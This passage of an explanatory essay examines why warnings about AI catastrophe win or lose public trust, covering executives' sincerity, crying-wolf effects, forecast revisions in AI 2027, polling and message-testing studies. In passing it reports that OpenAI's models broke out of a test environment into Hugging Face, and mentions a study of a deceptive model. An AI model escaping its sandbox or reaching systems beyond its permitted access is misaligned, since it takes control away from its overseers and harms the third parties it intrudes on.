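The companies' requests have also changed since 2023, when Calo expected white papers and workshops. By 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory testing, government power to block unsafe models and slower development, all of which could cost Anthropic far more than a workshop. But asking for a rule still costs a company much less than obeying one, and a company can ask in public for something it expects never to happen. Anthropic would be more convincing if it delayed a profitable model on its own and showed what the delay had cost.

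Alexander's evidence makes a deliberate hoax very unlikely, at least in Amodei's case. It is much weaker evidence against the milder suspicion that sincere people say what they believe more often, or more loudly, when it suits their company. The accusation of regulatory capture depends least on sincerity and has to be settled by reading the proposed rule, since an executive who is terrified of AI could still propose one that ruins smaller competitors.

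### Did the warnings cause the distrust?

Amodei blames AI's poor image mainly on a decades-old distrust of institutions, not on the warnings. So in the August 2026 statement that Willison quoted, he rejected advice that Anthropic run a more cheerful marketing campaign. He said people have heard the claim that AI will cure cancer so often that most think it's deceptive, and that only "actually curing cancer" would work. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

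Some evidence supports him. In an August 2023 poll listed by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, 82% of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Distrust was therefore already high within a year of ChatGPT's release, though the pause letter and the extinction statement had come out by then. Trippenbach and colleagues describe AI as part of a wider sense of grievance. Wealthier people are more optimistic about AI and also trust institutions more, while people who feel the system works against them tend to see AI as part of that system.

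YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found in October 2026 that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. An industry can evidently have a poor reputation without its executives saying that their product might kill everyone.

Amodei's explanation fits Gallup's figures less well. Distrust that goes back decades should change slowly, but trust in businesses' use of AI improved for two years and then fell in 2026, most sharply among young adults. Something recent must have contributed, which may have been the warnings, fewer openings for young workers, or people's own experience with AI at work. The Irish Times partly blames the industry's mixed messages, since the same executives promise to cure disease and warn of disaster.

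Comparing public trust in individual executives would help separate these explanations. If people distrust Zuckerberg, who plays down the danger, as much as they distrust Amodei, the warnings probably aren't the main cause. Quinnipiac's question doesn't allow that comparison because it asks about "the leaders of AI companies" as a group.

People can distrust these leaders without ignoring what they say. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so at least 60% of Americans both distrust the leaders and want independent standards for their companies. An executive's warning could strengthen support for such standards even among listeners who suspect a sales pitch, because a dangerous product and a dishonest seller are both reasons to supervise a company.

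## What happens when predicted disasters do not arrive

Listeners can check whether a warning comes true more easily than they can judge the speaker's motives. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, AI had caused no catastrophe. That month, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, moderated the DealBook Summit panel *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). He said people were starting to discount AI safety advocates' predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

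Roose called this a *crying wolf* problem, meaning that speakers lose their audience when they raise alarms and no danger follows. The boy in the fable was lying, but most people who use the phrase about AI mean only that somebody worried about something that turned out fine. They apply it to warnings that have little in common.

### What counts as a false alarm

A speaker who says that AI will take over by 2027 has made a dated prediction. If 2027 ends without a takeover, the speaker was wrong, and how badly depends on how sure they sounded. Giving a 10% chance of disaster is a low-probability warning, and a decade without disaster doesn't contradict it because the speaker already thought disaster was unlikely.

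Some alarms are calls for precaution, which people can make without believing that a disaster is imminent. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its model GPT-2, and critics still mock the idea that it was too dangerous to publish. The company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction, and wanted time to study the problem. The 2023 pause letter also called for caution without predicting that the next model would kill anyone.

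Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to give a date for the disaster he predicts from superintelligence. Nothing that happens before somebody builds a superintelligence can prove him wrong. His refusal may be honest, since he may not know the date, but listeners have some reason to distrust a prediction that the speaker can postpone forever.

### A search for failed predictions

About a month after Roose's panel, a supporter of the AI safety movement looked for failed predictions, starting with published accusations of crying wolf. These included social media posts, an opinion piece in *Forbes* and a remark by Roose on a podcast. None cited a specific prediction of catastrophe that had since proved false. Some critics had treated calls for regulation as forecasts. Critics had also accused Hinton, but his 2023 prediction that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years can't fairly be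 called false before 2043.

The writer then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction that had failed. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and no reply met the standard. This is weak evidence because, as the writer admitted, most of the writer's followers were on the same side of the debate. The standard was also strict. A speaker can suggest that disaster is close without naming a year, and listeners may remember that impression. The lack of citations from people who accuse others of failed predictions is better evidence, since they have a strong reason to quote one.

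The search did find some embarrassing examples. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models whose training took between 10²³ and 10²⁶ *FLOP*, or individual calculations. It said that such models could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned, and wanted developers to withdraw any that they couldn't prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released Llama 2-70B, a model above the lower limit, for anyone to download.

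The writer called that limit a mistake that contributed to the crying-wolf effect, but not a failed prediction. The distinction is correct, but it doesn't fully excuse the proposal, because demanding strict rules at a certain level implies that the danger there justifies them. A listener who then sees many models at that level do no great harm can reasonably conclude that the danger was very small.

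Some people accused the protest group StopAI of having claimed that every model above 10²³ FLOP risked causing extinction, and of later removing the claim from its website. A writer who reported the accusation couldn't confirm it but didn't find it surprising. Speakers can also get a reputation for false alarms because of how other people present their work. One researcher complained that a popular Twitter account had made an experiment on a deceptive model sound like a real escape attempt. A reader who compared the post with the researcher's own words replied that the account had quoted the researcher almost word for word, omitting only that the researchers had set up the situation.

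Sarah Guo, an investor on Roose's panel, complained more broadly that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The same writer looked into this and found only smaller fears. Victorian doctors thought the jolting of trains might drive passengers insane, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several fatal accidents. The closest parallel was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that a man in Hawaii sued to stop in 2008, fearing it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that the collider was safe, while AI researchers haven't reached any such agreement about superintelligence.

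### What three quiet years should teach a listener

Suppose one speaker gives a 10% chance of an AI disaster within ten years, spread evenly at 1% a year, and another gives a 90% chance within three years. A listener judges each speaker separately, and at first considers that speaker's view and the view that there is no risk equally likely. Three years then pass without a disaster.

If the first speaker was right, the chance of three quiet years was 97%. If there was no risk, it was 100%. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief in the first speaker's view should now be

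(0.5 × 0.97) / (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%

The same calculation for the second speaker uses 0.10 in place of 0.97. The table also includes a speaker who, like Yudkowsky, gives no date and says only that disaster will follow superintelligence. Nobody builds superintelligence in those three years.

| Warning | Chance of three quiet years if the speaker is right | Belief in the speaker's view afterwards |
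|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 97% | 49% |
| 90% within three years | 10% | 9% |
| No date | 100% | 50% |

The listener should hardly change their mind about the first speaker. Even after the full ten years without a disaster, their belief would still be about 47%. If that speaker kept giving a 1% chance every year, it would take about 229 years without a disaster for belief to fall to 9%. In September 2026, Hubinger estimated a chance above 10% within a decade, which is close to the first speaker's estimate. Three years without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence about whether he was right.

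When a predicted disaster does not arrive, audiences may judge a speaker who gave only a probability as harshly as one who predicted it confidently, because in both cases they saw a frightening headline and then nothing happened. People tend to remember the danger and forget the percentage. They may also think of everyone who warns about AI as one group, so the most confident speaker's failed prediction counts against the rest.

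A prevented disaster also looks like a false alarm. Before 1 January 2000, many people feared that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Programmers had been working on the problem for over a decade, but when the date passed without much trouble, the public remembered the episode as a panic.

Suspicion of low-probability warnings is somewhat reasonable, though. If a speaker gives every danger a 10% chance, no single quiet year can prove them wrong, so listeners need a longer record to judge them. Suppose the speaker gives twenty separate dangers a 10% chance each and none of them happens. If the estimates were right and the dangers were independent, there was only a 12% chance of that result. A listener who at first thought it equally likely that the estimates were right or that the dangers had no chance of happening should now think there is about an 11% chance that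 the estimates were right.

### Apocalypses that expired

Nobody can build a record of correct extinction forecasts, because no audience will ever see one come true. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, found the same problem with forecasts of climate catastrophe. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), they collected 79 forecasts going back to 1970, and the dates of 48 had passed uneventfully by the end of 2020. The predicted catastrophe was 22 years away on average in the 11 forecasts made before 2000 and 21 years away in the 68 made afterwards.

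About 43% of the climate forecasts mentioned no uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, and other forecasters in less than half of theirs. But the forecasts that mentioned no uncertainty had more search results. People who look for climate predictions online are therefore more likely to find the overconfident ones, which helps explain how a careful speaker can lose trust because of someone else's mistake.

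Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failed forecasts can undermine trust in the underlying science, but they studied the forecasts, not how audiences responded to them. Other dangers suggest that people can keep worrying about a disaster for decades without it happening. When YouGov asked Americans in 2025 for the most likely causes of human extinction, more chose nuclear war than anything else, eighty years after anyone last used a nuclear weapon in war. However, they know that nuclear weapons exist and work, whereas superintelligence does not exist yet.

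David Rode advises forecasters to show first that they can get small predictions right. AI forecasters have plenty of chances to do this. Someone who expects a catastrophe in fifteen years can predict what AI will be able to do next year, and listeners can check whether the prediction was correct.

### How many false alarms are worth giving

A shepherd who warned of wolves only when certain would lose a lot of sheep. If an alarm would prevent an attack, and losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as raising an alarm, the shepherd should raise one whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. Most of a sensible shepherd's warnings will therefore be false.

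For the same reason, it can be a mistake for AI safety advocates to insist that none of them ever worried about an early GPT model. They may be right about the history, but by rushing to deny the worry, they concede that even one warning not followed by a disaster would be shameful. Others then learn to keep quiet until the danger is obvious, which may be too late with AI.

The argument leaves out the burden on the neighbors who run up the hill. Suppose that for them, losing the shepherd's flock is only ten times as bad as a wasted trip. They should come only when the chance of a wolf is above 10%, so they will accept up to nine false alarms for every real one. A shepherd who shouts whenever the chance reaches 5% could give them nineteen false alarms for every real one. They will learn to stay at home, even when the shepherd can see the wolf.

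In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the shepherd could avoid losing his neighbors' trust by shouting how likely a wolf is. The neighbors could then ignore a 5% warning and respond to a 50% one without having to decide whether he is a liar. This only works if he reports the chances honestly and the neighbors keep track of what he reports.

Unlike the danger in the fable, extinction from AI would kill the neighbors too, but they would still disagree about when to respond. A pause in AI development could cost an investor a fortune and a retired teacher almost nothing, so the investor will ask for much stronger evidence, even if both believe the speaker.

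### What happens after false tornado warnings

The best evidence that people stop responding to warnings after false alarms comes from weather forecasting. In the United States, forecasters count a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that 74% of warnings over the previous five years were false. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods had mostly found that false alarms did not change what people did.

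Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe storms and asked what they had done when warned. People were less likely to seek shelter or take other protective steps in counties with a higher share of false alarms. The estimate implies that the odds of taking protective action were about 18% lower where that share was ten percentage points higher. The researchers believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link, and they called for considerable caution until other studies confirmed it.

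People in the survey were mostly unaware of how often the warnings were false. On a scale from 1 to 10, nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. A county's actual record of false alarms didn't predict these ratings once the researchers controlled for other factors, but trust in local weather forecasters did. People may respond to false alarms without keeping count of them, or the counties may have differed in some unmeasured way.

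People also disagreed about what a false alarm is. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it, and a few of them talked about being lied to. When a predicted disaster doesn't arrive, one person can therefore conclude that forecasting is hard and another that the forecaster is dishonest.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more casualties in places with more false alarms, after controlling for other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of warnings were false in 2011, a year of devastating tornadoes. The meteorologist James Spann told The Christian Science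 Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that he had no doubt the false alarms killed people there.

Issuing fewer warnings would reduce false alarms, but forecasters would miss more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter found that the harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of earlier notice. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't save lives just by accepting more false alarms in exchange for earlier notice, or the reverse. The shepherd's 99 false alarms look less attractive on these figures, since each one makes the next warning a little less useful.

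The effect could be weaker for AI than for tornadoes, because people in tornado country get many warnings and learn within about an hour whether each one was right, while a warning about the next decade can't be proved wrong until the decade is over. But it could also be stronger, because people who warn of extinction can't point to earlier warnings that came true. About a quarter of tornado warnings do come true, which gives residents a reason to keep listening.

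### Fears of a backlash in 2023

Some people who fear extinction from AI anticipated this problem. In 2023, when heads of government had just begun discussing the subject, one member of the field warned colleagues that they might have succeeded too much, too soon. The writer thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and worried that by 2028 the public would have seen AI's benefits and some smaller-scale harms, making the alarm of 2023 look a bit silly. The real danger might begin just as politicians remembered how foolish they had looked in 2023.

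The writer advised colleagues to say openly that they didn't know the date and that it could well be more than a decade away, and to explain why the work had to begin anyway. The writer also advised them not to antagonize researchers who study bias and other present harms, because in five years those researchers might seem to have been right.

One reader replied that nobody would call the warnings a false alarm if AI kept improving. Even if the dangerous systems were 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing remarkable things by 2033, and people would expect more. The writer accepted this as a strong counterargument. Another reader disagreed, saying that people who benefited from impressive and apparently harmless AI would become less willing to believe in the danger and would complain that "doomers" had held back something wonderful.

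Both replies assume that AI keeps getting better, but they differ over whether the public treats better AI as a sign of danger or safety. The public's reaction may depend on whether anything goes wrong as AI improves. Americans' concern about extinction fell between 2023 and late 2024, which fits Roose's claim that people were discounting the warnings, but the fall may have had other causes.

### The setbacks of late 2025

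The charge of crying wolf was strongest in the second half of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August after Altman had promoted it for months, and many users were disappointed. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes David Sacks as saying "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent human-level AI harmful and "effectively proven wrong".

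GPT-5 was a poor test of the warnings. OpenAI had raised the expectations that GPT-5 failed to meet, and one disappointing product doesn't contradict a forecast of a 10% chance of disaster over ten years. Sacks and Krishnan also favored light regulation, so they had a reason to say the question was settled. Their remarks show how opponents can use a missed expectation, but not that anyone stopped trusting the people who gave the warnings.

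The journalist behind Obsolete interviewed 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time". The change had not weakened their commitment. Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, thought much more work was justified even if dangerous systems were 30 years away. A skeptic could reply that headlines about danger in the next few years had helped make the subject famous.

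### How *AI 2027* moved its dates

The best-known date comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025. AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become superintelligent. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI development slows down and one in which AI wipes out humanity. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their *mode*, the single most likely year, and that their *medians*, the dates by which they thought the chance was 50%, were later. The median can come after the mode because AI might take decades longer than expected but can't arrive before today.

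AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of those medians for two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The medians are for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the authors define roughly as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
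|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

After *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo pushed his median forecast back by about two and a half years and Lifland by about three and a half. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo as saying that progress seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The press made the change sound bigger and odder. The Irish Examiner's headline, "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", made a revised forecast sound like a postponed event. Lifland complained that several newspapers had compared the old mode with the new median and implied that the authors were once confident about 2027.

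The complaint is justified, but *AI 2027* has the year in its title. Someone with the same fears as its authors criticized them for sacrificing credibility in 2027 to get attention in 2025. Most people who heard of the scenario never saw its probability distribution, so they took the title as the prediction.

Listeners also have to decide whether a forecaster who moves a date is learning or making excuses. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* cites Elon Musk's prediction, made roughly every year from about 2018, that Teslas would drive themselves within a year or so. Its author feared that AI forecasters would do the same, or find a way to claim they had been right all along. A forecaster who only ever moves a date later, and by about as much time as has passed, deserves to be suspected of making excuses. Kokotajlo and Lifland published their old figures and their reasons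 for changing them, and soon moved their dates earlier again.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they reported that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the measures they could quantify. In July they raised this to about 75%. By that standard, the scenario overestimated the pace of progress but was far from absurd.

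### How 2026 changed the verdict

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved one median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast was for when an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. By August, the team's dates had moved slightly earlier again (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

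In November, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The forecasters, whom newspapers had teased in January for predicting too much, now said they had underestimated AI progress. They expected AI to replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

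Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that many underestimated AI progress. Expert forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still predicted progress that was too slow. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Todd had a stake in the answer because he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, though he judged his own forecasts too slow as well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses forecasters who instead expected too much progress in 2025.

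The progress of 2026 also weakened a common argument against the warnings. Critics had pointed out that up to 2025, decades after researchers first speculated about these things, nobody had seen AI sustain self-improvement or form plans of its own. This was already weak evidence against predictions that they would happen later. Since then, AI has sped up AI research, and OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment and into another company.

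Some former skeptics have given credit to the people who warned about AI. One reporter who dismissed talk of AI risk at a conference in 2015 wrote in 2026 that this had been a clear mistake, and that he now trusted the people he met there much more. A reader who had thought AI would come to nothing agreed that those people had been right about its progress, but still doubted that their work had made it any safer. Both skeptics already spent time among people who discuss these questions, so their reactions can't be taken as typical of the public.

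They were also giving credit for a forecast about what AI could do. The speakers now have a fairly good record on capabilities, so their next forecast of capabilities should be taken more seriously. That record is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would want to kill people, or would succeed if it tried.

Other predicted dates are approaching. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says that events will probably prove this clearly false by mid-2027, and that it is hard to tell what probability Anthropic meant. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

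Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 50% chance of happening by a certain date, a skeptic gives it 5%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the disaster happens, the listener's belief in the forecaster should rise from 50% to about 91%. If it doesn't, that belief should fall only to about 34%. A forecaster who names a date and a probability can therefore gain more credibility from being right than they lose from being wrong, at least with listeners who calculate this way.

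Those listeners would also have to remember the condition about slowing down. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both called for slower development, and the November forecasters want a pause. If development does pause, AI may miss the predicted date because people took the warning seriously, and anyone who remembers only the date will count it as another false alarm.

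## When concern turns into action

In the polls of September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A few weeks later, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections. Of these adults, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). If both polls describe the same public, at least 38% of Americans worry that AI could threaten human survival but don't count AI among the issues most important to their vote.

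### Why a grave danger can rank low

People can easily tell a pollster that a danger concerns them when the question covers only that danger, but a question about priorities makes them choose between dangers. They notice higher grocery prices every week, while extinction has no date and there is nothing obvious they can do about it. They can put the cost of living first and still think extinction would be far worse.

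Voters also have little reason to base their vote on AI if they don't know which party would handle it better. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42% of registered voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 29% the Republicans, but 16% had no opinion. No more than 6% had no opinion on any of the other six issues in the poll.

AI ranks low partly because people count some of their worries about it under other problems. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025, AI ranked below unemployment and several other problems, yet 57% worried about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as one of a larger set of pressures on their lives. A worker who fears losing a job to AI may therefore tell a pollster that the main problem is unemployment. This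 probably happens less with fear of extinction, because no older issue on the list covers it.

Low salience matters because politicians pay most attention to the issues voters rank highly. On other issues, according to research that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, elites and institutions influence policy more than the public does.

### Whether AI has risen since 2025

Sander Volten, founder of the Seismic Foundation, announced the survey in its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) by saying that public opinion was "tinder-dry" among five groups of politically active people and that a single scandal could set it alight.

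Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson describe a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Given a list, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. Many said AI "taking control" was a major source of anxiety. But the ranking question was about the future, which favors a danger that people expect to grow.

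Americans rarely mention AI when asked an open question about the country's main problem. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% or less named computers or technology from April to October 2026, even after the September warnings of extinction. In October, 26% named the government and 17% named the cost of living.

These surveys show that AI is still well behind the leading issues in the United States. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also puts the economy among the leading issues, with health care and the Iran war. None of the surveys repeats the Seismic Foundation's question, so they can't show how far AI has risen since 2025.

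Opinion of AI has worsened faster than its ranking among political issues has risen. In Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University, 47% of adults under 30 thought AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue and 15% a less important one. But people can expect AI to matter more in politics without planning to change their own vote.

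Data centers may be the AI issue that prompts the most political action. EconoTimes reports that 72% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community, and that 30% of registered voters called data-center construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports growing concern about AI's effect on the environment. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". It is harder to organize a protest against extinction risk because it isn't tied to a particular place.

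### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings might move people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online using 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

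This method is called *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff. A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as most likely, subtract the number of times they chose it as least likely, and divide the result by the number of times they saw it. In an invented example, 100 people each see the same four messages once.

| Message | Most likely to make them act | Least likely | Score |
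|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

Unlike ordinary ratings, this method prevents people from rating everything highly. In the Clearer Thinking study of October 2025, 403 people rated 16 worries about AI one at a time. Travis M. found in *Study Report* that the average was above "somewhat concerned" for 15 of them, including superintelligence. Such ratings do little to help a campaigner choose one message for a leaflet.

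In the real test, jobs scored highest, and the three messages about children also did very well, with similar scores. Weapons did moderately well. People more often rejected the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain a large gap. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) used a different method and found a similar order. The public's top concerns were misinformation, lost jobs and privacy, and fewer people worried about threats to civilization.

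In the detailed results, existential risk ranked worst or second-worst of the six themes for most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract overstates this by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

### What the scores leave out

MaxDiff scores measure how each message performs relative to the others. In the invented example, the table would look the same whether all 100 people would sign a petition after reading any of the messages or none would ever sign one. The scores always add up to zero when every message appears equally often, so some message has to score below zero even if every message works. Trippenbach and colleagues showed that extinction was less persuasive than jobs, but not that it failed to persuade.

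An average can also hide a committed minority. A message that 30 people choose as most likely to move them and 30 as least likely scores zero, as does a message that nobody chooses either way, but only the first would bring people to a meeting. Ten people who would spend their weekends working to prevent extinction may help a movement more than 40 who would sign one petition about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved people in AI safety, themselves included, to act. They regard that community as unusual, and they are probably right, but its response shows that the message mobilizes some people.

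Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One of the mental health messages, in which a speaker describes AI as a good therapist that made them doubt reality, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. The other two averaged about zero. A better extinction message could likewise have raised the extinction theme's average. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style, but they tried only a few styles.

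The participants also reported what would make them act, but nobody checked whether they did. This matters most for jobs, the winning theme. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. A message about jobs could therefore win the test but lead more people to retrain than to write to Congress.

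Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI. Of the other two, one works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The foundation had been promoting talk of jobs, children and relationships as the way to reach people since July 2025, three months before the test. But the researchers want to prevent catastrophe, so they had no obvious reason to hope that warnings about it would do worse.

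### Three explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings don't move people to act. They acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and did not test them on AI.

Some people may be put off by extinction warnings because they avoid thoughts of death, but this can't explain why extinction scored below other deadly subjects. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defend their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. But messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill, did better than those about extinction. Messages about children did better still, even though focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. The research on health warnings also found that frightening messages usually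 work.

Another proposed reason is *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps multiplying. If a capability doubles every year, it grows 1,024-fold in ten years. Someone who expects the first year's gain to repeat would predict only an 11-fold increase. Experiments have found this bias even among highly educated people. It could explain why a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic, but it is less useful for explaining why people who already accept the danger still rank it low. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people a few questions about compound growth and checking whether those who do well are more likely to choose the extinction messages.

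The last reason is that extinction from AI is remote from people's own experience. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues use this to explain why the 1983 television film *The Day After* could mobilize people against nuclear war. Viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the Second World War. The same explanation fits the opposition to local data centers, which people can relate to their own lives.

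Yet people often care about harms that don't touch them. Travis M. found that 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. Messages about children were the second choice of people without children. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a group of about 31 million people across the five countries, whom they call World Guardians, who vote, sign petitions and worry about future generations but don't think their own jobs are especially exposed. These people seem to need a danger they can picture more than one that threatens them personally.

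Search data support that reading. Worldwide searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the first international summit on AI safety. Searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers covered the death of Adam Raine. Most people searching had presumably never met him, but they could picture what had happened. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search figures are volatile and don't predict lasting political action.

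An image that contradicts what people expect of AI can also weaken a warning. *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI* reports that respondents to the Seismic Foundation's survey expected AI to have its most positive effect on biosecurity and pandemic prevention. Someone who warns them of an AI-designed virus has to overturn that expectation first.

### When an incident replaced the executives

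The research firm Engagious had a chance to compare a warning from authority with a real event. It held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026, and again on 13 and 20 August. In these *dial tests*, participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script.

The July script cited the warnings of Musk, Altman and Amodei, which persuaded liberals but not conservatives. By August, the full extent of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had come out, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like conjecture or scaremongering now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

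Conservatives who distrust technology executives had a reason to discount the July script, but they only had to believe that the incident had happened to accept the August one. The incident also gave participants something to picture, and they brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. These familiar stories seem to have helped here once people heard of a real case, although Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make the danger look like entertainment.

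The August script began with present problems, including jobs, data centers, harm to children, loss of privacy and the feeling that AI is dehumanizing. It then described the incident as an emerging problem, before moving to future problems in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or AI itself threatens humans. It ended with specific rules. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, companies would report worrying incidents and have a way to shut AI down in a crisis, and the government would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centers.

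Specific rules mattered to conservatives, who distrusted bureaucracy and disliked the general idea of "more regulation." Some liberals liked the rules but doubted that anyone would enforce them. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States set for itself, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

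This is promising evidence for using real incidents, but it comes from a few small groups, and Engagious gives no numbers. The August script also differed in other ways. It admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, which AI users hadn't believed about themselves. Engagious did not test the four steps in another order, so a script that opened with the incident instead of present problems might have worked as well.

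The July focus groups supported all six rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so an extinction warning may not be needed to win approval for such rules. It could still affect how urgently people want them, or whether they support stricter measures, which the groups didn't test.

### Could campaigns on everyday harms win the wrong rules?

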